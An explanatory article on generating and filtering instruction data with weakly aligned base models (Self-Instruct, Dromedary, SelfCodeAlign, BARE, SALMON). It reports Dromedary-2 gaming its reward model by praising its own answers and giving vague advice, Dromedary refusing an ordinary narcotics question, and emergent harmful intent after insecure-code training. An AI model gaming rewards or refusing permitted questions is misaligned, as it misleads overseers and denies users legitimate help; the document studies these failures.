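# Quality filtering of instruction data generated by weakly aligned language models

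## Why a model's own training data need checking

Quality filtering is the removal of faulty examples from the instructions and answers that developers use to train a language model as an AI assistant. People used to write most of these examples. Since about 2022, developers have often had the model write its own, which is cheap, but the model does not yet follow instructions reliably, so its examples can be faulty. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tried this in *SELF-INSTRUCT* with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. For about $600 in usage fees, GPT-3 produced some 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked answers. One of the researchers reviewed a sample and found problems in 46 percent of the examples.

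Each example, called an instruction pair, contains an instruction, any input it needs, and the answer. In "List the country names in this paragraph", the request is the instruction, the paragraph is the input, and the list of countries is the answer. Many instructions need no input, and the division between instruction and input is not fixed. A request for an essay on school safety can be written as a single instruction, or as an instruction to write an essay with "school safety" as the input.

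### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text, not yet to follow instructions. Given the start of a document, it produces a likely continuation, which can require skill at a task. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. A model needs some grasp of long multiplication to continue that page accurately. So a base model may well be able to do a task, but it processes an instruction as the first line of a document, which could continue with something other than an answer.

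OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes GPT-3's poor behaviour partly to the mismatch between predicting internet text and doing what a user wants. In OpenAI's example, the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with similar requests to explain the theory of gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, since a page that contains one such request often contains a list of them.

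Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 the written definitions of 119 language tasks it had not trained on, with 100 test cases for each and no worked examples. It scored 6.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording of an output overlaps with that of a reference answer. Most of the output was irrelevant or repetitive, and it did not stop where an answer should. After training on pairs it had generated itself, the model scored 39.9.

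The 6.8 probably understates what GPT-3 could do. The researchers let it generate up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) without any marker to cut it off, and a correct answer followed by a page of extra text overlaps poorly with a short reference answer. T5-LM, another base model about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, scored 25.7 on the same test. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to think the failure is shallow. A base model followed instructions once three hand-written rules were applied to its word probabilities: slowly raise the chance of ending the text, lower the chance of a few particular words, and penalise any word already used. The first and third rules directly address running on and repetition.

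### In-context examples and fine-tuning

The older remedy is to change the document the model continues. A developer places worked examples, called in-context examples, in the prompt for the model to imitate, without any training. When several instructions with answers are followed by one more instruction, a likely continuation is an answer to it. Marks and colleagues describe an early assistant from 2021 whose prompt opened with fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. The same method makes it possible for a base model to write training data, because a model shown complete pairs of instructions and answers will write another pair.

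The drawback is that the examples take up room at every use. In Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, the prompt that steers the model's answers, made of five examples and a list of written principles, runs to more than 1,700 tokens. Fine-tuning removes the need for it. This is further training on a chosen set of examples, here instruction pairs, and it changes the model's weights so that the bare instruction is enough. Call the instruction with its input x, and the tokens of the answer y₁, y₂ and so on. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

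loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning on a generated instruction-answer pair raises the probability of every token in the answer, whether or not the answer is true or safe. Truth and safety therefore have to be judged separately, before training starts. This is the basic reason for a filter, which is any step that discards some generated pairs before training.

Faulty pairs do some harm to the model trained on them. Wang and colleagues replaced all the answers in their data with better ones from InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model, and left the instructions as they were. The GPT-3 that they trained on the new pairs did 10 percent better in human evaluation. One could argue that the harm is still small. OpenAI describes its own fine-tuning as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, with under 2 percent of the compute and data of the original training. If fine-tuning mainly teaches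 a model to answer and then stop, a wrong answer in the right form still teaches most of that, and Wang and colleagues say roughly this about their own faulty pairs.

### Self-alignment and distillation

That experiment is a case of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Several well-known open assistants of 2023 were trained this way, including Alpaca, on 52,000 examples by OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, and Vicuna, on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. In self-alignment, the model generates or selects its own training data without a stronger model's help. Sun and colleagues built an assistant called Dromedary from the base model LLaMA-65b with fewer than 300 lines of human-written text. They object that Alpaca and similar assistants still depend indirectly on a great deal of human labour, because people had to produce the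 data that aligned the models they learned from.

In self-alignment, a model generates its own training data. This model can be called weakly aligned because it is a base model, or one with very little tuning, and follows instructions unreliably. A stronger teacher would make fewer mistakes, but *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024), a paper on programming models, lists several reasons to do without one. The terms of service of commercial models may forbid using their outputs to train other models, and the resulting data cannot carry a permissive licence. A stronger teacher may not exist, as is always the case for whoever has the strongest model. Stronger teachers also make errors, and their style of answer may differ too much from the student's.

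Cost is a strong reason to avoid human writers (Meta's Llama 3 used 10 million human-annotated examples, according to Wei and colleagues) but a less clear reason to avoid a commercial teacher, since generating the whole dataset with GPT-3 cost a few hundred dollars. Self-alignment also doesn't avoid licence restrictions entirely, as Sun and colleagues' base model was itself available only for non-commercial research.

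Some evidence suggests that a model can do as well when trained on its own data as on a stronger model's. Wei and colleagues had CodeQwen1.5-7B, a small programming model, write its own tasks and answers, and kept only the answers that passed tests. After fine-tuning on this data, it solved 67.1 percent of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, at the first attempt. Fine-tuning on outputs from the much stronger GPT-4o gave 65.9 percent. The difference is two problems out of 164, so I would treat the result as a tie, though even a tie with GPT-4o is surprising. Wei and colleagues expect a model's own data to be competitive only when the teacher model is not far ahead, which is consistent with GPT-3's gain from InstructGPT's answers.

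### One pair from prompt to training

In an invented example, a program gives the base model a numbered list of existing instructions and leaves the next number blank. The model fills it in with "Sort these train departures from earliest to latest." A second prompt contains several complete instruction-answer pairs and ends with the new instruction. The model writes an input, "14:05, 09:40, 11:15", and an answer, "09:40, 11:15, 14:05". It then starts another task, as base models do, and the program cuts the text off there.

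Suppose the program requests a second answer and gets "09:40, 14:05, 11:15". Both answers have the right format and length and contain the right three times, so a format check would pass both. A check on the order would keep the first pair and discard the second. Fine-tuning then omits the worked examples and trains the model to produce the sorted list from the instruction and input alone.

If the misordered list had stayed in the training set, training would have raised its probability in the same way. One such pair among 50,000 probably has no measurable effect. But a model's mistakes tend not to be random. A model that missorts times once may well do so in many pairs of this type, and training then reinforces the mistake consistently.

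### How a pair can be bad

Some generated instructions ask for things a language model cannot do. Wang and colleagues print a faulty pair in which the instruction is to find out whether "you" have any friends who like football or chess, and GPT-3 answers with a Python function that searches a list of friends. A pair with an impossible request can still be useful. Sun and colleagues deliberately generated questions that a model cannot answer, such as ones about future events, because a model can learn from answers that admit this.

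In other pairs, the instruction is sound but the input is unsuitable. One of GPT-3's instructions is to identify the job candidate with the highest salary, but the input is six rows of consecutive numbers with no salaries. Another is to write a story from a list of words, but there is no list.

A wrong answer can be hard to spot when it is fluent and orderly. GPT-3's instructions for buying a car anonymously with bitcoin had the seller sign the buyer's transaction with the seller's own key. This would not work, because only the buyer's key can release the buyer's bitcoin.

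Training data need checking for harm as well as error, because accurate instructions for hurting someone are still bad to train on. Training on a harmful pair may also affect a model's behavior beyond the topic of that pair. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code went on to express a desire to harm humans. However, a harmful request paired with a sensible refusal is good training data, so a filter that checks only the instruction will discard useful pairs.

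Duplicates are a flaw in the dataset as a whole, even if each copy is good. An instruction-response pair that appears ten times counts ten times in the loss and takes the place of nine others that might have taught the model something new.

These categories overlap, and people apply them unevenly. GPT-3 answered the instruction "The house on fire! go!" with advice to fetch a pan of water from the kitchen, which is wrong and could get someone killed. It answered the question "What is your salary?" with a snippet of Python, and the annotator accepted the instruction but rejected the answer. It also answered the question about friends with Python, but there the annotator rejected the instruction and accepted the answer.

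### How base models have changed since 2022

GPT-3 learned from text that people had written before chatbots were common, but this is no longer the normal case. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, lists the data used in mid-training, the last stretch of the base model's training. Of 100 billion tokens, 5 percent came from Flan, a collection of instruction data, 1.1 percent from a set made for fine-tuning assistants, and about 6.5 percent from five collections of synthetic reasoning traces. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage that mixes a large new collection of instructions and responses into ordinary text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites findings that even 1 percent of instruction data at this stage substantially reduces the fine-tuning needed later.

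Assistant text can also enter training data unintentionally. The developers of DeepSeek-V3-Base used only web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data on purpose, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers by OpenAI's models. People outside the developer can't easily rule this out for newer base models in general. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares OpenAI's older davinci-002 to the uncontaminated steel, made before the atomic tests, that scientists prize.

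Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding prompt and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and Liu and colleagues call it nearly a pure base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but 23.8 percent when given four worked examples first. Liu and colleagues suspect that its training text included questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain both why it always tried to answer and why it scored lower with examples, but they could not confirm this.

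Leaked or added chatbot text does not fully explain why base models refuse harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) sent 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48 percent on average. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web text dates from before ChatGPT, refused about half. But its refusals were short and blunt, and it sometimes just repeated the instruction, whereas the two newer models often sounded like chatbots. These differences may not be due to its age, since it is also a less capable model.

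Old failures also persist. For *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models by trial and error on mathematics problems. Early in training, the models often failed to stop and produced irrelevant or very long text. Several models needed simpler prompts because complicated ones made training unstable.

A recent base model that writes its own training data may be passing on what it absorbed from ChatGPT, which would make self-alignment partly distillation. Because of this exposure, results from GPT-3 probably overstate how often a current model will ramble or miss the point of an instruction. They are a poorer guide to how often it will be wrong, since a model can learn an assistant's style without learning the facts.

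Clean base models are now hard to find for comparison. According to Arcee AI's early 2026 post *Trinity Large*, most releases called "base" have had some instruction data in their training. The company therefore published TrueBase, an extra checkpoint of its 400-billion-parameter model, saved after 10 trillion tokens and before any instruction data. But other models must have written at least a trillion tokens of TrueBase's training text, because the full training set had 17 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic, and only 7 trillion came after TrueBase.

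## Generating instructions from seed tasks and topics

A base model that generates training data must first write instructions, and these depend heavily on its prompt. Wang and colleagues generated 52,000 instructions from GPT-3 with Self-Instruct, a procedure that several later methods build on. It starts with 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example, which the researchers and their labmates wrote without consulting existing datasets.

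### The Self-Instruct loop

A program draws eight instructions at random, six from the seed tasks and two from those GPT-3 has already generated. It lists them as Task 1 to Task 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list, and the program stops it if it reaches Task 16, so each call yields at most seven new instructions. The program discards those that overlap too much with existing ones and adds the rest to the pool, where they can be drawn for later prompts.

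The two generated instructions are included for variety, and the other six keep human writing in every prompt. At seven instructions per call, the final dataset needed nearly 7,500 calls at minimum. With six seed tasks used in each call, the average seed task appeared in more than 250 prompts.

Next, GPT-3 classifies each new instruction by whether it is a classification task, one with a small set of possible answers. The prompt contains 31 instructions from the seed tasks, 12 labelled as classification and 19 as not. Detecting hate speech in a Reddit thread counts as classification, but ranking countries by population does not. The result determines how GPT-3 writes the task's instances, each of which consists of an input, if the task needs one, and its answer.

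### Input first or output first

The natural order is to write the input before the answer. GPT-3 receives several complete tasks and the new instruction, then generates both. Wang and colleagues found that this works poorly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every answer was the same. A model trained on such pairs could learn to give that answer regardless of the sentence.

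A filter that examines one pair at a time will miss this fault, because each pair may be good on its own. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues prevented it by having GPT-3 write the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one. For the grammar task, GPT-3 would have to write one sentence with an error and one without. The prompt includes a worked example for sentiment, with a sentence for each of the labels "mixed", "positive" and "negative". The mixed sentence praises a restaurant's food and complains about its slow service.

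Output-first generation has its own weaknesses. Because the label is chosen before the input is written, the input may not match it. The contrast between labels can also be too easy. In the prompt's hate-speech example, the hateful thread is an openly racist sentence and the harmless one is about grilling steak, so a model could tell them apart by subject alone. The method also fits some tasks badly, such as "Select the oldest person from the list", one of the examples for the classification check, where the possible answers are unknown until there is a list. Wang and colleagues still mention unbalanced labels as a problem in their finished data.

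The process produced 52,445 instructions, of which 11,584 were classification tasks, and 82,439 instances, or about 1.6 per instruction. Of the instances, 35,878 had no separate input. Instructions averaged 16 words and answers 19. GPT-3 was much better at writing tasks than at completing them. In a sample of 200, the reviewer judged that 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task but only 58 percent of the answers were acceptable.

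### From question types to topics

In Self-Instruct, the subject of a new instruction depends on which eight examples the program happens to draw. Sun and colleagues wanted more control over the subjects for Dromedary, and in particular more questions that a model was likely to get wrong. Alongside ordinary Self-Instruct, they ran a version they call topic-guided red-teaming (red-teaming means probing a system for failures). They wrote 20 types of question that a fixed model with no way to look things up cannot answer or may answer wrongly, including questions that need legal expertise, real-time information or knowledge of future events. Each type comes with a sample topic and question.

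The base model then generates instructions in two steps. First, it is given a type and told to list ten varied topics, each a noun phrase of up to three words. A program removes duplicates. The model is then given 20 hints, each a topic with its type, and told to write 20 short instructions, a mixture of questions and commands, that are beyond a model's abilities or likely to lead it to make false statements.

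For the type "questions that require knowledge of future events", the human-written sample has the topic "Election" and asks who will win the presidential election in 2028. As an invented example, suppose the base model proposes "Mars landing", "Stock prices", "Olympic Games" and "Mars landing" again, and the program drops the repeat. The second prompt then includes the hint "Mars landing, future events", and the model writes "Name the first person to walk on Mars." An honest answer has to say that, as far as the model knows, this has not happened yet. If the model names an astronaut instead, the instruction and answer form a harmful pair.

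The topic prompt changes only in the type it names, so the model gets the same request many times and the variety has to come from random sampling, which temperature and top-p control. Temperature T turns each token's probability p into p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a value below 1 favours the most likely tokens. Top-p then limits the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Sun and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.98 for both kinds of instruction. Wang and colleagues had used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.5.

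The sampling settings for GPT-3 and Dromedary differ greatly. Suppose five possible next tokens have probabilities of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. With the GPT-3 settings, the model can choose only the most likely token, while with the Dromedary settings it can choose any of the five. Wang and colleagues could use the narrower settings because their eight examples changed from call to call and they penalized tokens that had already appeared. Looser sampling adds variety but also produces more odd and faulty text.

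Sun and colleagues generated 267,597 prompts with ordinary Self-Instruct and another 99,121 with a topic-guided version. Before answering a prompt, Dromedary's base model lists which of 16 written principles apply. For the ordinary prompts, it often chose the principles on reasoning, working step by step and creativity. It chose those on reciting relevant knowledge and giving balanced views of controversial subjects more often for the topic-guided prompts. Topic guidance therefore added material that ordinary Self-Instruct covered thinly.

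It is less clear that a model cannot answer the new questions. At least six of the 20 sample questions ask for encyclopedia facts, such as the chemical formula of water, the location of the Great Barrier Reef and the birth name of Lady Gaga. Only three plainly need information from after the model's training: the weather in New York, the winner of the latest World Cup and the 2028 election. Samples like these would help explain why the set called for recitation so often.

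One of Dromedary's published failures suggests that generating the right question did not ensure that the model learned the right response to it. When asked about today's weather in New York, the trained model responded with the city's population and land area. Almost the same question appears in the list of generated samples, and one of the worked answers in the answering prompt shows a correct refusal to answer a question about the weather. The heavy use of recitation in the training data may have contributed to the failure, though Sun and colleagues did not test this.

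### Concepts from code

Public code is a richer source of seeds than 175 handwritten tasks because there is so much of it. For SelfCodeAlign, Wei and colleagues collected 5.4 million Python functions that came with a written description. They removed functions that failed an automatic check for type errors, returned no value, resembled benchmark problems or nearly duplicated another function. They also used a language model to remove functions with poor descriptions, which left about 249,000. Much of the quality control in this method happens before the model generates any instructions.

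The base model first lists the programming concepts in a function, and then writes a task from those concepts. The program adds a randomly chosen difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and category (function, class or whole program). One seed is a two-line function that takes an email address and returns "www." followed by its domain. From it the model extracted "domain extraction from email addresses", "URL manipulation" and "string manipulation". The resulting task was bigger and more useful than the seed. It was to write a class that extracts domains, splits web addresses into their parts, searches text for patterns and checks whether an address is valid.

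Wei and colleagues tested both parts of the design by fine-tuning CodeQwen1.5-7B and scoring it on HumanEval+. The model solved 65.2 percent of the problems with the concept step and 59.8 percent without it, a difference of nine problems out of 164. They think a raw function in the prompt distracts the model, since text in that format is rare in its training data. Selecting seeds carefully mattered less. With random code snippets as the seeds for the concept step, the model solved 64.0 percent, only two problems fewer, which could easily be chance.

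Concept guidance improves the tasks much more than the correctness of the answers. When Wei and colleagues paired each task with a randomly chosen answer, only about 24 percent of the answers passed the tests the model had written for them.

### Feedback from training

All these methods choose their seeds before training begins, whereas *SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) updates them during training. It generates instructions and trains a model on them in parallel. After skipping the first ten training steps, it finds the batch of 16 examples with the largest gradient norm every ten steps. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change to the weights that would reduce the loss fastest, so a batch with a large norm has a strong effect on the model. Instructions from that batch become new seeds unless they are too similar to existing ones.

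Weak seeds leave the pool. The system scores each one by the share of instructions generated from it that survive the overlap check:

seed score = instructions kept / instructions generated

In Kim and colleagues' example, 21 of the 25 instructions generated from prompts containing a particular seed have been kept, so the seed's score is 0.84. The next prompt that includes it produces five instructions, of which four are kept, and the score falls to 25 out of 30, or 0.83. Each prompt contains three seeds, and all three get the same credit, so a poor seed can score well when it appears with good ones.

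Neither signal measures correctness. The seed score rewards instructions with new wording. A large gradient can mean that the model has something to learn from a batch, but a badly wrong answer can also produce one, because the model assigns that answer a low probability. The system may therefore promote faulty examples and generate more like them.

The benefit is also smaller than it sounds. Kim and colleagues report a 5.2 percent accuracy gain over Self-Instruct for Llama-3-8B, but the average score over four benchmarks rose only from 46.1 to 46.9. The 5.2 percent matches the average of the four relative gains, and most of it comes from one benchmark, where the score rose from 4.6 to 5.4. The new method also uses a looser overlap rule and composes batches differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. The clearer gain is 36 percent fewer calls to the generating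 model, which comes from the looser rule. The main experiment used GPT-3.5 as the generator, so it is distillation, but the feedback method would also work with a model that generates its own training data.

### Variety from base models

One advantage of a weakly aligned generator over a polished assistant is that its output is more varied. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa et al., 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, giving each the same three examples. One task was to write newsgroup posts, with the model choosing the subject from 20 groups. In 500 posts, the base model covered 19 of the groups and the tuned model 14.

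They also had both models write school mathematics problems, converted each problem into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the average similarity between pairs. A lower score means the problems are more varied. The base model scored 0.313 and the tuned model 0.421, even though the tuned model sampled at the higher temperature. Prompting GPT-4o to adopt a different persona for each problem lowered its score to 0.308, but Zhu and colleagues found that the personas mostly changed the story around the problem rather than the mathematics.

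The base model's problems were also worse. To measure quality, Zhu and colleagues mixed one generated problem with three real ones and asked GPT-4o to pick out the poor one. Their method, BARE, tries to keep the variety and repair the faults. The base model writes a draft, and an instruction-tuned model then corrects it under orders not to change the theme. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions:

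| Source of the training problems | Average similarity | GPT-4o failed to spot it | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 21.8% |
| Tuned model alone | 0.421 | 51% | 17.8% |
| Base model alone | 0.313 | 44% | 22.4% |
| Base drafts, corrected by the tuned model | 0.305 | 54% | 29.8% |
| Base drafts, corrected by GPT-4o | 0.302 | 64% | 35.8% |

Correction raised quality without reducing variety. A second round of work does not fully explain this, because drafts from the tuned model, corrected by the same model, gave only 25.4 percent. The harm from the tuned model's uncorrected problems is less certain, because the paper reports 17.8 percent in one place and 22.4 percent in another.

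The advantage did not hold on a task about predicting the output of programs. There the base model's drafts were less varied than the tuned model's because they kept repeating phrases from the three examples in the prompt, and the corrected drafts from the 70B models did no better than the tuned model's own data (25.6 against 26.0 percent). BARE also needs an instruction-tuned model to correct the drafts. A developer who has only a base model can still use its variety, but has to discard bad drafts instead of repairing them.

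### Where guidance fails

Good prompts make some filtering unnecessary. A filter can remove surplus examples with the same label but cannot create examples of missing labels, whereas output-first generation produces examples of each label from the start. Similarly, if a model has written nothing about a topic such as law, filtering cannot add it.

Generated instructions also reflect the limits of whoever wrote the guidance. The 175 seed tasks came from people around one university research group. Wang and colleagues note that seed tasks about coding make the model more likely to write new coding tasks, so kinds of tasks with no seed are presumably rarer. They also expect their method to help more with tasks that were common in GPT-3's original training text. Asking for diversity in the prompt does not remove this bias, because the model still fills in the most probable topics.

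Removing duplicate topics doesn't prevent all duplicate questions. A check for exact repeats would keep both "Olympic Games" and "Summer Olympics", and the model may well write the same question for each. Different types of question can also lead to the same topic, so a weather question might appear under both real-time information and future events.

The human-written examples can be wrong too. One example in the prompt GPT-3 used to generate instances asks for all the country names in a paragraph about the James Bond novel *Dr. No*. The model answer lists eight items, and four of them are "English", "British", "German" and "Chinese", which are not countries. The researchers used a fixed set of examples for this step, so this one was in the prompt for every task that GPT-3 handled input-first. A faulty example in the prompt can do more harm than a single faulty pair in the output because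 it can affect thousands of pairs.

A well-guided instruction can still contradict itself. One task from SelfCodeAlign is to write a function that counts how often one string occurs inside another without overlaps. The instruction includes an example in which "abababa" contains three non-overlapping occurrences of "aba", but there are only two unless overlaps count. The model's answer counts overlapping occurrences and returns three, which matches the model's own tests, so the pair passes.

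## Answering under written principles

GPT-3 wrote good instructions far more often than good answers. For Dromedary, Sun and colleagues tried to improve answers with written rules, in a procedure called Self-Align. Whenever LLaMA-65B answered a generated instruction, its prompt contained 16 principles for an AI assistant and five worked examples of how to apply them. The prompt took up about 1,800 tokens, so the researchers limited each output to 256 tokens.

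The researchers brainstormed the principles themselves, drawing on Constitutional AI (Anthropic's method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers under written rules), Microsoft's Bing chatbot and research on prompting. Most of the principles are a single sentence. Some concern conduct, such as discouraging illegal or harmful activity (principle 1) and giving both sides of a controversial topic (14). Others concern technique, such as reciting relevant passages from sources like Wikipedia (8) and showing the steps before the answer (13). Several cover the model's limits, stating that it should admit when it doesn't know something (7), that it has no real-time information (9) and that its knowledge ends in 2021 (12). Under principle 2, however, the model should provide up-to-date information, which is not entirely consistent with principles 9 and 12.

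### An internal thought, then an answer

In the first worked example, a user asks who the president of the US is in 2025. In a short passage labelled "internal thoughts", the assistant notes that the question is about 2025 but its knowledge ends in 2021, and it selects principles 3 (be helpful), 7 (candour) and 12 (dated knowledge). It then answers that it cannot predict the president in 2025 because its knowledge stops in September 2021, that Joe Biden was president at that time, and that the user should check a current source. Principle 12 accounts for the date in this answer, principle 7 for the admission that it cannot predict the president, and principle 3 for the extra information.

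Sun and colleagues wrote all of this by hand, including the thought. For a new instruction, a program places the instruction after the fifth example, and the base model continues with a thought and an answer in the same format. Call the principles and examples P, the instruction x, the thought z and the answer y. The model then generates in two steps, where ~ means "sampled from":

z ~ p(z | P, x), then y ~ p(y | P, x, z)

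The answer depends on the thought, so when the model names the candour principle in its thought, it is more likely to admit ignorance. One instruction was to name the characters in the 2023 season of *Stranger Things*. In its thought, the model classed this as a future event and chose principle 12, and its answer followed the president example almost word for word.

A misjudged thought can spoil the answer in the same way. When instructed to name the most lethal narcotic, the model generated the thought that narcotics are illegal, so it chose principle 1 and refused, even though the question has an ordinary public-health answer.

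In Constitutional AI, which some researchers still use, the model answers first and applies the principles afterwards, the reverse of Self-Align. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) used Mistral-Instruct to answer 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, criticise each answer under one randomly chosen principle, and revise it. A random principle may be irrelevant to the question, whereas Self-Align lets the model choose the relevant ones. However, Self-Align requires every principle to fit into the prompt at once. Sun and colleagues point out that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, already had at least 58 rules in 2023.

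### Rejecting a faulty question

Under principle 4, the model should first assess whether a question is valid and ethical. Together with the candour principle, this lets the model reject a faulty instruction in its answer, so the pair is still usable.

One test question for the finished Dromedary was why it is important to eat socks after meditating. OpenAI's InstructGPT offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain out of its altered state. Alpaca called eating socks an important part of mindfulness practice. Dromedary said it was unable to answer and suggested library books on meditation, as if the premise were true and only the answer were missing. This is better than inventing a benefit, but Text-Davinci-003 did better by replying that there are no known benefits.

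The worked examples may explain this. In three of the five, the assistant admits that it lacks information (about the president, the weather and a private individual). It doesn't reject a false premise in any of the five, and it never selects principle 4 in its thoughts.

Assessing the question also doesn't guarantee a consistent answer. When asked to share a positive experience from today, the model chose principles 3 and 4 and replied that it was a static language model with no sensors. It then listed two positive experiences anyway, saying it had learned many new things today and helped many people.

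### Principle engraving and verbose cloning

To avoid such a long prompt in every conversation, Sun and colleagues trained the behaviour into the weights, which they call principle engraving. They discarded almost 30 percent of the answers and fine-tuned the original LLaMA-65B on the rest. They removed the principles, worked examples and thoughts, leaving only a short introduction of the assistant before each question. In the notation above, the model generated y with P and z in its context, while training raises the probability of y given little more than x. This is generally called context distillation. Here, the teacher and student are the same base model with different prompts.

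Sun and colleagues report that the engraved model did better on alignment benchmarks than the base model with the full prompt. They suggest that training directly on good answers generalises beyond the training questions.

The engraved model's answers were too short, and sometimes consisted of Wikipedia-like passages that didn't address the question. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second round, verbose cloning. They gave the engraved model a prompt describing "Dromedary (extensive)", an assistant that specialises in long, detailed responses, and had it answer the generated questions again. Then they fine-tuned the original LLaMA-65B on 358,777 of these longer answers, leaving out the prompt.

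This second dataset is about 100,000 pairs larger than the first, because the engraved model answered all the questions again, including those whose first answers the filter had removed. The filter therefore affected the final Dromedary mostly indirectly, through the model that wrote its training data.

### Benchmark results and the "verbose tax"

Sun and colleagues tested both versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false claims out of a model, and on a helpful-honest-harmless test of about 200 items. On each item, the model must prefer the better of two answers.

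| | LLaMA-65B | After engraving | After verbose cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: truthful | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Helpful-honest-harmless test overall | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Engraving raised the share of truthful answers by 17 points but the share that were both truthful and informative by only 4. An answer that makes no claim counts as truthful, so most of the gain came from answers that said little. The LLaMA scores on TruthfulQA come from that model's own paper, so the comparison is rough. On the other test, nearly all the improvement was in harmlessness. Honesty rose by 0.02, or about one item, since each category has around 50 items.

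Sun and colleagues call the drop from 0.85 to 0.83 a "verbose tax", by analogy with the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that alignment training can cause. Longer answers improved the model's written responses but made it worse at several multiple-choice tests, and Sun and colleagues did not determine why. On this test the drop is roughly four items out of 200, mostly in the category "other", and could easily be due to chance.

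Dromedary's reported score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was 69 percent, higher than GPT-4's. This is weak evidence that Dromedary was more truthful, because its developers used a modified way of ranking the options and took GPT-4's score from OpenAI. When GPT-4 compared written answers to general questions, it rated Dromedary above Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 but below ChatGPT and Vicuna.

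### How much the principles contributed

Sun and colleagues did not remove individual principles and train again, leaving that experiment to future work. Without it, we can't tell whether the gains come from the principles, the five examples, the filter or the training itself.

Their results do allow a partial comparison. They trained a version of Alpaca from LLaMA-65B in a similar way, but on answers by Text-Davinci-003 and without principles. It scored 0.79 overall on the helpful-honest-harmless test and 0.76 on harmlessness, so fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain Dromedary's 0.91. The worked examples don't fully explain it either, since none of them contains a harmful request. Principle 1 is the most likely reason that Dromedary refused such requests so often. However, its refusals closely follow the form of the examples, stating that a language model is unable to help and then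 giving a numbered list of other information.

There is better evidence against the stronger claim that principles ensure good answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Dromedary sometimes invents facts in violation of its own principles. In one of the five worked examples, a user asks who Zhiqing Sun (the paper's first author) is, and the assistant correctly says it has no information and asks for context. Asked the same question after training, Dromedary described a Chinese-American professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, born in 1966. The invented biography begins with "Here is what I know about", a phrase from the worked example about alpacas, where the assistant recites an encyclopedia entry. Dromedary's failed answer about the weather in New York starts the same way, and there too the model recited information when it should have admitted ignorance.

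Even the answers that Sun and colleagues picked to illustrate the principles have faults. The answer for principle 10, which is to ask for clarification, contains no such request. For principle 15, on creativity, the instruction is to write a haiku with lines of five, seven and five syllables, but the first line of the answer, "Rainy days are boring", has six. A list of startups founded by former employees of large technology companies includes Amazon Web Services, which is part of Amazon. A principle can make the model attempt the right kind of answer, but it doesn't give the model missing facts or the ability to count syllables.

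### Using principles to score answers

In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built their next system, Dromedary-2, using written principles to score answers as well as to write them. They started from LLaMA-2-70b and used six worked examples and 31 principles, 17 for generating answers and 14 for judging them. With a larger context window and examples in a fuller style, it did well without verbose cloning.

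After a first round of fine-tuning, the model writes two answers to a question, A and B. It then reads one principle and chooses between them. Its preference under that principle is

score = log p(A) − log p(B)

averaged over both orders of presentation, because models tend to favour a particular position. Suppose, as an invented example, that the score is +0.4 under a principle about brevity and −1.9 under one about honesty. If both principles apply, the one with the larger difference decides, so B wins. Sun and colleagues also reversed some principles at random, for example by asking for an answer that avoids the question. From many such cases they trained a reward model, a separate model that takes a question, an answer and a few principles and returns a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusted Dromedary-2 to earn higher scores.

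Models often learn to raise a reward model's score without improving. Dromedary-2 began to praise its own answers, give general advice instead of solutions and add unnecessary teaching examples. Sun and colleagues gave the same reward model an additional principle against each habit, and they report that this worked markedly well. This approach spares developers from collecting new human judgements, though someone still has to notice each habit first.

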